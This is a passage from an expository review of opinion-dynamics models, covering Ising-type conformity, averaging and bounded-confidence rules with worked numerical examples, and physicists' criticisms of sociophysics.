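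Write the opposed majority as m = −u, with u positive. The mean-field equation becomes u = tanh(β(u − h)), and solving it for h gives

h = u − artanh(u)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. This is the bias that exactly balances a majority of size u. If β is above 1, it rises with u at first, reaches a peak and then falls. At the peak its slope, 1 − 1/[β(1 − u²)], is zero, so u² = 1 − 1/β. The largest bias that an opposed majority can balance is therefore

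h_max = √(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β.

For β = 1.5, u = √(1/3) ≈ 0.577 and artanh(u) ≈ 0.658, so h_max ≈ 0.577 − 0.439 = 0.138. With a stronger bias, the equation has no solution on the no side, and the group moves to yes however large the initial majority for no. This threshold is a modest preference, since an agent with a bias of 0.138 chooses yes only 60% of the time when it sees the others evenly split.

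With a bias of 0.1, below the limit, the outcome depends on the initial split of opinions. A large group that starts evenly split ends with about 95% at yes. If more than about 66% start at no, the group instead settles with about 88% at no, even though each member would choose yes 57% of the time if the others were evenly split. Physicists call this state metastable because it lasts a very long time even though the bias favours the state with a yes majority.

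How long an opposed majority lasts depends heavily on the size of the group. In the example with a bias of 0.1, chance would typically undo the opposed majority after a few dozen updates per agent in a group of 50, but only after more than a hundred million updates per agent in a group of 1,000. The limit h_max marks where opposed majorities become possible in a very large group, but a small group just inside the limit may not keep one for long.

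### Agents on a grid

The critical value depends on the network. Ising found that a line of agents has no lasting majority unless the agents conform perfectly. For a square grid with four neighbours per agent, Lars Onsager's exact solution of 1944 gives a critical value of βJ = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.4407. The mean-field approximation gives 0.25, where the four neighbours' combined influence, 4βJ, reaches 1. It underestimates the conformity required because an agent on a grid responds to its neighbours rather than the group's average, and those neighbours may belong to a local patch of the minority opinion. Castellano and colleagues describe how the population divides into patches of limited size below the critical conformity strength, so neighbours agree more often than chance although the whole population has no majority. The agent in the first table has βJ = 0.5, slightly above the critical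 value, and a large grid of such agents has a long-run majority of about 96%.

A group can fail to reach agreement even without noise. In *Freezing in Ising Ferromagnets*, Spirin, Krapivsky and Redner simulated square grids of up to 512 by 512 agents, with opposite edges joined so that every agent had four neighbours. Exactly half the agents, placed at random, started at yes. Each agent followed the majority of its neighbours, or tossed a coin if they were tied. About two thirds of the runs ended in unanimity. In the other third, the grid froze into straight stripes of yes and no, usually two of similar width.

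The stripes last because an agent on a straight boundary has three neighbours who share its opinion and one who doesn't, so it never switches. An agent at a corner has two neighbours who hold each opinion and can switch freely, which gradually wears away any patch with corners. A stripe only one agent wide is also vulnerable, because each agent in it has the same even split of neighbours.

Barros, Krapivsky and Redner (2009), in *Freezing into Stripe States in Two-Dimensional Ferromagnets and Crossing Probabilities*, explained why the proportion is close to a third. The small patches soon merge into a few large ones, whose layout determines the outcome. A patch that stretches across the grid in only one direction straightens into a stripe, while one that stretches across in both directions takes over the grid. In their simulations, the layout after 200 rounds of updates matched the final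 one in more than 99.8% of runs. Barros and colleagues could therefore use formulas from percolation theory, the study of when random patches connect one side of an area to the other. The formulas give a freezing probability of 0.3388 for a square grid with joined edges and 0.3558 for one with ordinary edges, in agreement with the simulations.

The result depends on an even start. If one opinion has a small initial lead, it almost always wins on a large grid, which it would not under copying. In three dimensions, even an equal split rarely leads to unanimity. Spirin and colleagues found it in only about one run in a thousand on a 30 by 30 by 30 grid. Most large grids ended with two intertwined camps, and some of the agents between them had evenly split neighbours and kept switching forever.

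Noise limits how far a group can agree, but a little noise also eventually gets a frozen grid out of deadlock. For a stripe to move, an agent on its boundary must first go against three of its four neighbours, which takes a time of order e^(4βJ). This makes a dent in the boundary and leaves the agents beside it with neighbours evenly split between the two opinions. On a grid L agents wide, the dent usually closes again, but with probability 1/L it spreads along the whole boundary and shifts it by one row. The two boundaries of a stripe need about L² such shifts before they meet, so the stripe lasts for a time of order L³e^(4βJ). On a grid of 100 by 100 with βJ = 2.2, five times the critical value, that is several billion updates per agent, compared with around 10,000 for the stripe to form.

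Bias also works differently on a grid. In a fully connected group without noise, an opposed majority can withstand any bias below 1. On a square grid, as Spirin and colleagues showed, even the slightest bias decides every tie. Patches of the favoured opinion then grow into rectangles, merge with nearby patches and keep expanding. If the grid is large enough, the favoured opinion wins even when only a small, scattered minority holds it at first. The metastability limit in the previous subsection therefore depends on the assumption that everyone hears everyone else.

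### Growth of camps under copying and conformity

Copying and conformity both treat the two opinions alike, and on a square grid both produce patches that grow over time. But under conformity a round patch loses area at a constant rate, while under copying its size stays the same on average. Physicists compare the effect of conformity to surface tension, which pulls a drop of water into a sphere.

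Dornic, Chaté and colleagues (2001), in *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension*, followed large round patches in the voter model. The ragged edge of each patch widened until it was about as wide as the patch's original radius, and the patch disintegrated. The share of neighbouring pairs that disagree also falls much more slowly under the voter model's copying rule than under the noiseless Glauber rule. Under the Glauber rule, it falls as 1/√t, so waiting a hundred times as long reduces it to a tenth. Under copying, it falls only from 16% to 11% between 1,000 and 100,000 updates per agent.

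Dornic and colleagues also varied the rule between these cases. If unanimous neighbours always prevail and a coin toss settles ties, the only remaining choice is the probability of following a three-to-one majority. Above 75%, patches grow as under the Glauber rule and one opinion takes over large areas, while below 75% the population stays disordered. Copying corresponds to exactly 75%, so a small departure from it in either direction sharply changes how a large population behaves. *Coarsening phenomena*, a 2014 review, cites this contrast as proof that symmetry between the two states does not alone determine how patches grow. This bears on the argument, discussed later, that the details of individual behaviour do not matter in large systems.

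### Conformity as a noisy best response

Nothing in the Glauber rule requires people to resemble atoms. Economists arrived at the same formula by assuming that people choose what pays them best. Suppose that matching a neighbour brings a benefit, so that an agent gains a from choosing +1 and −a from choosing −1, where a = JΣs + h as before. Suppose also that it has private reasons for and against each option that no observer can see. The agent chooses +1 if its private reasons for −1 outweigh those for +1 by less than 2a. If the difference between these private reasons follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, the probability of choosing +1 is

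P(+1) = 1/[1 + e^(−2βa)] = ½[1 + tanh(βa)],

which is the Glauber rule. On this reading, β is large when private reasons vary little and small when they vary a lot. The noise need not be error, because an agent that goes against its neighbours may have a perfectly good reason. Mullick and Sen report that William Brock and Steven Durlauf built a model of this kind in papers of 1999 and 2001 and arrived at essentially the mean-field theory of magnetism.

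The mean-field equation is the same whether agents' private reasons change from one decision to the next or stay fixed for life. If the reasons are fixed, however, a population can keep a stable majority without anybody changing sides, whereas Glauber agents switch continually. As with the noisy voter model, the percentages holding each opinion would not be enough to tell the two cases apart.

In game theory, a coordination game is a situation in which people gain by making the same choice. The next table gives an agent's payoff from one neighbour in two such games.

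| Game | Both choose A | Agent A, neighbour B | Agent B, neighbour A | Both choose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two messaging apps | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Working alone (A) or on a joint project (B) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

In both games, A's payoff is 3 higher than B's if the neighbour chooses A, and 2 lower if the neighbour chooses B. The agent therefore does best to choose A whenever more than 40% of its neighbours do. In Ising's terms, both games have J = 5/4 and a bias of 1/4 per neighbour towards A, so agents behave identically in them. But everyone choosing A is better than everyone choosing B in the first game, and worse in the second. Game theorists call A the risk-dominant option because it is the better reply to a neighbour who is equally likely to choose either. The bias reflects this advantage to an individual who is unsure what others will do, and it can lead a group away from the choice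 that would benefit everyone most.

After an earlier study of noisy choice, Blume (1993) analysed such games without noise on a square grid in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*. He showed that if the risk-dominant option is so attractive that an agent adopts it when only one of its four neighbours has, two adjacent adopters will eventually convert everybody. Neither gives it up, because each has the other as a neighbour, and their other neighbours adopt it when they update. A single adopter converts everybody with probability 4/5. The adopter and its four neighbours are equally likely to update first, and the option dies out only if the adopter updates first, because none of its neighbours use it yet.

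Blume contrasted this with a population in which everyone responds to everyone else. Such a population needs lasting randomness to move it towards the risk-dominant option, whereas on the grid, local variation in the starting choices can be enough. Spirin and colleagues found the corresponding effect in magnets, where a bias too weak to overturn an opposed majority in a fully connected group can still win on a grid.

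The economic reading is the strongest case for using the Glauber rule to describe people, because it makes every term stand for something researchers could in principle measure. But the agents respond to their neighbours' present choices without looking ahead, which Blume acknowledges is a form of bounded rationality. The exact S-shape also depends on an assumed distribution of private reasons. And it is easier to see how people benefit from matching others when they choose a messaging app than when they form a belief about a fact, where they may follow others because they think the others know more.

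### Mutual and equal influence

The Glauber rule can be applied to any pattern of influence, but an energy exists only if the influence of agent i on agent j equals the influence of j on i, because the energy has a single term, −Jsᵢsⱼ, for each linked pair, and that term changes by the same amount whichever agent switches. *Statistical Mechanics of Spatial Evolutionary Games* describes the corresponding condition in economics. In potential games, payoffs take the place of energy, and noisy Glauber-type choice leads to the same long-run probabilities as in a system of interacting particles.

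One-way influence breaks the condition even in a group of two. Suppose A ignores B and chooses by tossing a coin, while B leans towards A with β = 1 and J = 1, and so sides with A 88% of the time. In one cycle, both start at yes, A switches to no, B follows, A switches back and B follows again. In the reverse cycle, B switches first each time and A happens to match it. The first cycle is (0.88/0.12)², or about 55, times as likely as the reverse. In a system with an energy, every such cycle is equally likely in both directions, so nobody could tell whether a recording of the opinions was playing forwards or backwards. Here a viewer could tell from the recording who leads and who follows, and no formula of the form e^(−βH) with Ising's energy gives the long-run probabilities.

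If the two influences have opposite signs, the pair may never settle even without noise. Suppose A wants to match B, and B wants to differ from A. B switches whenever they agree, and A switches whenever they disagree. No energy function can fall with every switch, because after four switches both opinions are back where they started and the energy must return to its starting value.

Influence can be unequal even when every tie is mutual. If people respond to the share of their contacts who hold an opinion rather than the number, a hub sways a contact with few ties more than that contact sways the hub, as also happens when people copy their contacts. The condition then holds only if linked agents have equal numbers of contacts. It also fails on platforms where influence runs one way.

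Simulations of the rule still run without an energy, and the mean-field equation still holds for a large group in which everyone responds equally to everyone. Stubborn agents' influence runs one way, but it acts on the others like a fixed bias, so the remaining agents can still have an energy of their own. However, the guarantee that a noiseless group eventually stops lowering its energy and the formula for how often a noisy group visits each arrangement both require influence among the agents who change to be mutual and equal.

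## Opinion change as compromise: averaging and bounded confidence

In the models of the last two sections, an agent has only two or three options and cannot settle between them. But many disagreements are about quantities, such as a tax rate, a forecast or a position between left and right, and someone who hears a different figure may move only part of the way towards it. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) gives the example of experts whom the UN asks to merge their estimates of the future world population into a single figure. The third account of social influence treats opinion change as this kind of compromise. An opinion is a number, usually between 0 and 1, and an agent's next opinion is an average of the opinions it takes seriously, including its own.

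### DeGroot's averaging rule

In DeGroot's model, agent i gives a fixed weight wᵢⱼ to the opinion of each agent j. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. All agents update at once:

xᵢ(t+1) = wᵢ₁x₁(t) + wᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + wᵢₙxₙ(t).

If W is the table whose i-th row holds agent i's weights, this becomes x(t+1) = Wx(t).

In one example, three agents, A, B and C, start with opinions 0, 1 and 0.4. Their weight rows are (½, ½, 0), (¼, ½, ¼) and (0, ½, ½), so A and C each listen to themselves and B but not to each other, and B listens to everyone.

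| Round | A | B | C | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.05 |

The opinions approach 0.6, although the plain average of the starting opinions is 0.47. The final value equals a weighted average that stays the same in every round of updating. Here that average is ¼A + ½B + ¼C, which is 0.6. B counts twice as much as A or C because A and C each give B half their weight, while B gives only a quarter to each of them.

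The row of numbers (¼, ½, ¼) is a left eigenvector of W with eigenvalue 1. The other eigenvalues, ½ and 0, determine how fast disagreement disappears. Any starting disagreement is a sum of two patterns. In one, A and C are on the same side of the consensus and B is equally far away on the other side, and a single round removes this pattern. In the other, A and C are on opposite sides of B, and each round halves the distance between them. In general, as Starnini and colleagues explain, the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value determines the speed. If it is 0.99, the group takes about 69 rounds to halve its disagreement.

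According to Hegselmann and Krause, a group with fixed weights approaches consensus from every starting point if and only if, after enough rounds, every two agents have taken some of their opinion from a common source. Two subgroups that ignore each other don't meet this condition. Neither do two agents who each give all their weight to the other, because they swap opinions forever.

If A, B and C copied one another at random, with their weights as probabilities, B's opinion would win half the time and A's and C's a quarter of the time each. The average of the winning opinions would again be 0.6, but no agent would ever hold that opinion. Averaging therefore turns what is only an expected value under copying into the opinion that everybody ends up with. (Later sections take up tests of averaging on language models and whether the agreed value is closer to the truth.)

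Averaging can stop short of agreement if the weights agents give each other shrink over time. In one of Hegselmann and Krause's examples, agent 1 never changes its opinion, and agent 2 gives that opinion less and less weight from round 2 onwards. If the weight in round t is 1/t, agent 2 still ends up agreeing with agent 1. If it is 1/t², agent 2 gets only halfway to agent 1's opinion. The two end up agreeing only if the sum of the weights over all rounds grows without limit.

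### Attachment to initial opinions

The psychologist Robert Abelson noticed in 1964 that a very broad class of models leads to universal agreement. Hegselmann and Krause quote him asking "what on earth one must assume" to produce the two camps that researchers had found in divided communities.

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen gave one answer to why disagreement lasts. In their model, an agent never quite lets go of its starting opinion:

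xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ × (weighted average of opinions at time t) + (1 − sᵢ) × xᵢ(0).

The susceptibility sᵢ lies between 0 and 1. An agent follows DeGroot's rule if its susceptibility is 1 and is stubborn if it is 0. If A, B and C all have a susceptibility of ½, they settle at about 0.27, 0.80 and 0.53, closer together than at the start but not in agreement. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce an example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third agent gives no weight to anyone else, so without the attachment to initial opinions all four would have ended at 75.

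If agents influence each other enough, a group in which some agents are attached to their starting opinions reaches consensus only if those agents agreed at the start. Lasting disagreement is therefore the normal result, but the model mostly preserves existing differences. In a fully connected group with equal weights and equal susceptibilities, each agent ends at a fixed mixture of its own starting opinion and the group's average. An even spread of opinions then narrows but stays even, so explaining how distinct camps form from it requires another mechanism.

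### Two rules with a confidence bound

In bounded-confidence models, the weights depend on the opinions. An agent takes another's opinion into account only if their opinions differ by no more than the confidence bound ε. Starnini and colleagues connect this assumption with confirmation bias and with people's preference for the company of those who resemble them. The models do not distinguish someone who dismisses a distant view from someone who never hears it.

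Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, all agents update at once, and each moves to the plain average of its own opinion and all others within ε of it. Suppose five agents start at 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Round | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 | 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.05, 0.13, 0.20, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.25, 0.57, 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.13, 0.13, 0.13, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.27, 0.51, 0.63 |
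| 3 | no change | 0.28, 0.28, 0.28, 0.35, 0.57 |
| 4 | no change | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 |

With ε = 0.25, the agents at 0.3 and 0.6 are too far apart to influence each other, and no agent lies between them. A gap wider than ε never closes, because agents above it average only opinions from above it and so cannot drop below its upper edge. Likewise, agents below it cannot rise above its lower edge. With ε = 0.35, the two agents do influence each other, which keeps the two sides of the group connected. By the third round all five agents are within 0.35 of one another, so in the fourth they all compute the same average.

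The Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, which Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues published in 2000, uses one conversation at a time. The program picks two agents at random. If their opinions x and x′ differ by no more than ε, both move towards each other by a fraction μ of the difference:

x becomes x + μ(x′ − x), and x′ becomes x′ + μ(x − x′).

Each agent moves a fraction μ of the way toward the other's opinion. μ is at most ½, the value at which the two meet in the middle. If their opinions differ by more than ε, neither changes. The model came out of a project on improving the European Union's agri-environmental policies, according to Lorenz's *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (2007).

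Under this rule, the outcome depends on which agents happen to meet first. If ε = 0.35 and μ = ½, and the agents at 0.6 and 0.8 meet first, both move to 0.7. They are then 0.4 away from the agent at 0.3, which is more than ε, so the group stays permanently divided. The same group would have reached consensus under the Hegselmann–Krause rule.

Under both rules, agents end up in clusters that lie more than ε apart, and the members of each cluster agree. With equal bounds, Hegselmann–Krause agents reach this state after a finite number of rounds, a result that *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) restates. Deffuant–Weisbuch agents usually only approach it. A Deffuant–Weisbuch conversation leaves the sum of the two opinions unchanged, so the group's average stays the same. The Hegselmann–Krause rule can change the average. For example, the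 five agents start with an average of 0.36 and, with ε = 0.35, agree on 0.352.

### The number of clusters

Most studies start from opinions spread evenly, or at random, between 0 and 1. Hegselmann and Krause ran their rule on the same 625 random starting opinions with different values of ε. Within 15 rounds, there were 38 different opinions at ε = 0.01, two camps at ε = 0.15, and consensus at ε = 0.25.

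The camps begin to form at the ends of the scale. An agent near 0 has neighbours on only one side, so it moves inwards. Opinions bunch up a little way in from each end, and agents within reach in the sparser areas move towards these bunches. Agents just above the middle then move up and those just below it move down, until the gap between them exceeds ε. With 50 evenly spaced opinions and ε = 0.2, Hegselmann and Krause saw the group split in round 6, even though every agent had only moved closer to those it listened to.

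Under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule, the number of large clusters is roughly 1/(2ε), rounded down. *Bounded confidence and Social networks* reports this result from simulations of 1,000 agents. It arises because each cluster draws in agents from about ε on either side, so it takes up about 2ε of the scale. The next table compares this estimate with Lorenz's (2006) calculation for the Hegselmann–Krause rule in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*. Lorenz tracked the share of a very large population in each of about a thousand narrow bands of opinion.

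| ε | Deffuant–Weisbuch, large clusters by the 1/(2ε) rule | Hegselmann–Krause, evenly spread population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.18 | 2 | 3, the middle one small |
| 0.16 | 3 | 1 or 3, switching irregularly as ε varies |
| 0.12 | 4 | 3 |

A single dominant cluster requires ε of about 0.27 under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule but only 0.19 under the Hegselmann–Krause rule. Even above the Deffuant–Weisbuch threshold, some agents can remain outside the dominant cluster. According to Lorenz's survey, very small clusters survive near the ends of the scale unless ε is at least 0.5, and others form between the large clusters. In simulations of modest size, these small clusters are often single agents, which the model's creators left out of their counts. Calculations for very large populations later showed that the rule regularly produces small clusters.

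The fraction μ mainly affects how long a Deffuant–Weisbuch group takes to settle, but a smaller μ also leaves fewer outliers. Starnini and colleagues explain that agents with intermediate opinions can draw outlying agents towards the centre, and have longer to do so when everybody moves in small steps. If the steps are large, the intermediate agents soon join a central cluster and leave the outlying agents behind.

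The thresholds also depend on which agents can influence each other. Starnini and colleagues report that the bound needed for consensus under the Hegselmann–Krause rule rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 when each agent in a very large population listens to a fixed number of contacts rather than to everybody within ε. The number of issues also matters. According to Lorenz's survey, groups dividing a fixed budget agree more easily when there are more projects, because spending more on one means spending less on others, but adding more issues makes agreement harder when the issues are independent.

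### When a larger bound produces less agreement

Less open-minded agents can sometimes agree more. In the table, a population with ε = 0.18 splits into three clusters, while one with a somewhat smaller ε can reach consensus. Lorenz found that for ε between 0.152 and 0.174, the population first forms three large clusters with two tiny groups in the gaps between them. Each tiny group is close enough to the central cluster and one outer cluster to interact with both, and it very slowly pulls them together. In one of these calculations, consensus took more than 20,000 rounds, and the population looked settled long before then.

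A smaller example shows how a larger bound can prevent consensus. Suppose four agents start at 0 and one each at 0.1, 0.51 and 1. With a bound of ε = 0.5, the agent at 0.51 cannot hear the four at 0. It averages its own opinion with those of the agents at 0.1 and 1, and moves to 0.54. From there it keeps both sides in contact, and in round four all seven agree on 0.19. With ε = 0.52, the same agent also hears the four at 0, and they pull it down to 0.23 in the first round. The agent at 1 has meanwhile moved only to 0.755, which is 0.525 away and just out of reach. No agent now connects the two sides, so the group ends with six agents at 0.12 and one at 0.755.

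In *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, Hegselmann (2023) concedes that his 2002 paper with Krause overlooked this behaviour and suggested smooth transitions, when they are actually "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". Averaging the results of many random starts had hidden the jumps. His new method lists every value of ε at which the process changes for a given starting arrangement. Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proved that this list is always finite. Hegselmann also found a case, mentioned in a footnote in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025), where a slight increase in ε turns a consensus into five clusters.

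The method requires exact fractions, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds numbers and a tiny error can change the outcome. One of Molignini's examples has five agents at 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.68 and 1. With ε = 3/8, the third and fourth agents are exactly 3/8 apart after one round, which is just close enough to influence each other, and the group eventually agrees on 0.42. If a rounding error put them slightly further apart, the calculation would wrongly produce two camps, at 0.22 and 0.76.

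This sensitivity is a reason to doubt the model's precise predictions about people, because nobody can measure a person's confidence bound to within a hundredth of the opinion scale. The general tendency for larger bounds to leave fewer clusters is safer to rely on than the model's prediction for a particular group.

### Noise and influence from beyond the bound

Starnini and colleagues list several ways of adding noise to these models, and they don't all have the same effect. Some modellers add a small random number to each opinion in every round. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, these nudges favour consensus in the long run because they make the centre of each cluster wander. Larger clusters wander more slowly, since individual nudges partly cancel out. If two clusters have 100 members each and the nudges have a standard deviation of 0.01, the gap between the clusters typically changes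 by 0.1 over about 5,000 rounds. Since the opinion scale is finite, the clusters eventually drift close enough to influence each other and merge, and nudges of this size hardly ever separate them again.

Other modellers let agents occasionally replace their opinion with a random one, which puts some agents back in the gaps between camps. If this happens often enough, opinions stay spread out and no camps form. If it happens rarely, most of these agents soon join a camp, but an agent close enough to influence two camps also pulls them slightly towards each other.

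A weak influence that ignores the bound is enough to end the division. Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, added an AI system that tells 500 simulated agents their average opinion. When all agents gave this average a weight of just 1%, however far it was from their own opinion, they converged on 0.5 even with ε = 0.02. This happens because the 1% weight pulls everyone towards the same point, while the other 99% of each new opinion is an average of existing ones. The distance between the highest and lowest opinions therefore shrinks by at least 1% a round, and halves in at most 69 rounds. When agents used the reported average only if it was within ε of their own opinion, separate clusters usually remained.

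Permanent camps thus depend on the assumption that people give no weight to views beyond their bound. If people give those views even a very small weight, the camps may last a long time, but the model no longer explains why they would last indefinitely.

### Unequal bounds

So far all agents have had the same ε. When some are more open-minded than others, one agent can influence another without being influenced in return. Suppose two agents who are 0.2 apart meet under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule with μ = ½, one with a bound of 0.22 and the other with a bound of 0.11. Only the more open-minded agent moves, which leaves them 0.1 apart. That is within the other's bound, so both move the next time they meet.

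A few open-minded agents can connect closed-minded camps in this way. Lorenz's survey describes a simulation with 192 agents whose bound was 0.2 and eight whose bound was 0.4. Two large clusters formed first, as expected from the majority's bound, but the group eventually reached consensus. *Heterogeneous bounds of confidence* (Lorenz, 2008) showed that a mixed population can reach consensus even when both bounds are well below the threshold for a uniform population. Bounds of 0.11 and 0.22 are enough in one of the survey's examples.

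One-way influence can also shift the group's average opinion. Open-minded clusters move towards closed-minded ones, so the final consensus may lie far from the initial average. If there are a few very closed-minded agents at each end of the scale, the open-minded majority between them may stay in the middle, split between the two ends or all move to one end, depending on how open-minded it is. Open-minded agents can also get stuck under the Hegselmann–Krause rule. With closed-minded camps of equal size at 0.2 and 0.8, an agent at 0.5 with a bound of 0.3 is influenced equally by both and stays at 0.5.

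Hegselmann and Krause tried a different kind of inequality, in which every agent's confidence bound is wider on one side than on the other. With a bound of 0.25 to the right and 0.10 to the left, opinions shift to the right. When the difference between the two bounds is extreme, a large camp forms at the right-hand end.

*Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, October 2026) showed that opinions in Hegselmann–Krause groups with unequal bounds may never settle. For years, simulations had suggested that they always do, but nobody could prove it. *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin, 2026) followed with examples for a related model, in which the bound belongs to the agent exerting the influence. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 found these examples, after many failed attempts, once the mathematicians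 thought to look for clusters of different sizes rather than single agents. By contrast, *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2024) proves that opinions in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model do settle under unequal bounds.

### Why averaging cannot produce new extremes

Let M be the highest opinion in the group at some moment. Each agent's next opinion is an average of present opinions, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Since none of these opinions exceeds M, the average cannot exceed M either:

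xᵢ(t+1) = Σ wᵢⱼxⱼ(t) ≤ Σ wᵢⱼM = M.

The same argument shows that no agent can fall below the lowest opinion. It applies to DeGroot's rule and to both bounded-confidence rules, on any network and with equal or unequal bounds, because it holds however agents choose their weights. It also covers Friedkin and Johnsen's model, since the starting opinions that agents hold on to are within the initial range. The only exceptions in this section are the versions with noise, which can push an opinion outside the range.

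Bounded confidence therefore produces camps by drawing agents away from the middle, without moving anyone beyond the original extremes. The five agents with ε = 0.25 start spread from 0 to 0.8 and end in camps at 0.13 and 0.70. The effective number of opinions falls from 5 to 1.9, so the group looks much more neatly divided. But polarisation, measured as in the first section by twice the standard deviation, falls slightly, from 0.60 to 0.56. These rules could not explain a survey finding that two camps had moved apart past where their most extreme members once stood.

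The limit also matters for group polarisation, psychologists' term for a group's joint shift towards an extreme. Averaging can produce a mild form of it. If three people start at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and the last has most of the weight, the group may agree on 0.78, well above its initial average, but it cannot agree on 0.85. For a group to end up more extreme than its most extreme member was at the start, agents must do something other than compromise, such as push away from opinions they dislike or grow more confident when others support them.

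## The objection that people are not spins

Several of the sharpest critics of sociophysics, the application of physics methods to society, are physicists. They accept the mathematics of the copying, conformity and compromise models, but object that a rule can be solvable without describing people.

### Rules that nobody observed

Paweł Sobkowicz reviewed manuscripts for several journals without holding an academic post. In *Modelling Opinion Formation with Physics Tools* (2009), he recalls asking for one manuscript's model to be connected with observed behaviour. The revised version replaced its few references to society with the statement that "we study the model because it is an interesting model". He argues that modellers choose rules that are quick to program or that yield a formula, and then judge the results by their own intuitions about people. For instance, square grids made sense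 when computers were slow, but he still found them in papers whose subjects did not call for a grid.

Schweitzer (2018), in *Sociophysics*, points out that agents in the voter model only copy one another and do not vote. He adds that physicists who simulated how children acquire language assumed a mechanism without justifying it. He considers most of the older models too simple to calibrate against data from a particular society.

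The sociologist Andreas Flache and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in their 2017 review, *Models of Social Influence*. Theorists had produced many models but seldom compared them, and few researchers had tested the models' assumptions about individuals or their predictions about groups. Comparison matters because models that look alike can behave differently. For example, one of the two bounded-confidence rules needs a much larger confidence bound than the other to produce consensus.

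By 2026 the situation had improved. Starnini and colleagues devote part of their review to experiments, elections, surveys and social media, and describe methods for estimating a model's parameters from data. One method finds the confidence bound that makes the observed opinions most probable. But most of the social media research concerns Twitter-like platforms or Reddit, and people may behave differently on platforms such as TikTok, where an algorithm has more control over what they see.

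Defenders reply that a simple model can answer questions that observation alone cannot. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron (2019), in *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation*, give the example of someone who says yes, hears others say no and still says yes. This person may be ignoring the others or deliberately opposing them. A second test, in which the others say yes, separates the two cases because only a contrarian would switch to no. A modeller can simulate a population with only one of these habits, which nobody could arrange in a real society. Jędrzejewski and Sznajd-Weron add that social scientists also build very simple models, such as Duncan Watts's threshold model, in which an agent adopts a behaviour once a certain share of its neighbours has done so.

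Jensen, one of the field's harshest critics, helped to produce a good example of such a result. His paper *The politics of physicists' social models* (2019) describes a version of Schelling's segregation model that he and colleagues solved exactly. A city has many blocks, which are 40% full on average. An agent's satisfaction is 1 in a half-full block and falls steadily to 0 as the block becomes empty or completely full. Agents move only if it increases their own satisfaction. Everyone could have a satisfaction of 1, but the population crowds into blocks that are about 71% full, where satisfaction is only 0.59, and leaves the others empty. An agent that moves to a crowded block ignores the extra crowding it causes there and the old neighbours it leaves in an emptier block.

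Jensen accepts that the model corrects the intuition that people who each pursue what they want will together get it, but he denies that it explains segregation in any actual city. He and colleagues later found that a vanishingly small share of altruists undoes the result. *A Biased Review of Sociophysics* (Stauffer, 2012) reports a similar problem with Schelling's original rules, which produce only small clusters. Large ghettos appear only with more randomness, as a paper in a sociology journal showed decades ago, though few researchers in either discipline noticed.

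### The appeal to universality

Many physicists go further and argue that most details don't matter. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto argued in *Statistical physics of social dynamics* that large-scale behaviour usually depends only on general features such as symmetries, the number of dimensions and conservation laws. A model with the wrong rule for individuals could then still describe the group correctly. Physicists call this universality, and it is among their best-supported ideas about magnets and fluids.

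Universality works because patches of agreement near a critical point become very large compared with the distance between neighbours. The overall state then reflects averages over so many agents that the exact rule they follow no longer matters. The critical value of βJ is about 0.44 on a square grid and 0.27 on a triangular one, where each agent has six neighbours, but on both grids the mean opinion just above the critical value grows as the eighth root of the excess. In a fully connected group, it grows as the square root. When β is 1% above its critical value, a large square grid has an 84% majority and a large fully connected group has only a 59% majority.

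Even where the argument holds, it covers how the majority grows but not the critical value, which is how much conformity a population needs before it forms a lasting majority. Finding that value for a real population would still require measuring the details.

The argument has four requirements. The system must be very large, because a finite group has no sharp critical point. The agents must interact locally, so that the group has patches to average over. Fully connected groups belong to a separate class with different growth laws. The models must share the same symmetries, such as treating yes and no alike. Finally, the system must be close to its critical point, because otherwise the patches are too small to average out the details. Some laws hold more widely, such as the 1/√t decline of disagreement under the noiseless Glauber rule, but they too describe the late stages of large systems.

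A committee does not meet the first requirement. Suppose it has five members, three at yes and two at no, who all hear one another and update one at a time. The table compares the probability that the minority wins in this committee with the probability in a fully connected group of a million that starts with the same proportions.

| Update rule | Committee of 5 | Group of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
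| Copy a random member | 40% | 40% |
| Follow the majority of the others, keep own opinion if tied | 0% | 0% |
| Follow the majority of the others, toss a coin if tied | 30% | practically 0% |

How agents handle ties makes no difference in the large group because ties hardly ever occur. In the committee, the tie rule gives the minority almost as good a chance as copying does. The difference between copying and following the majority matters at both sizes.

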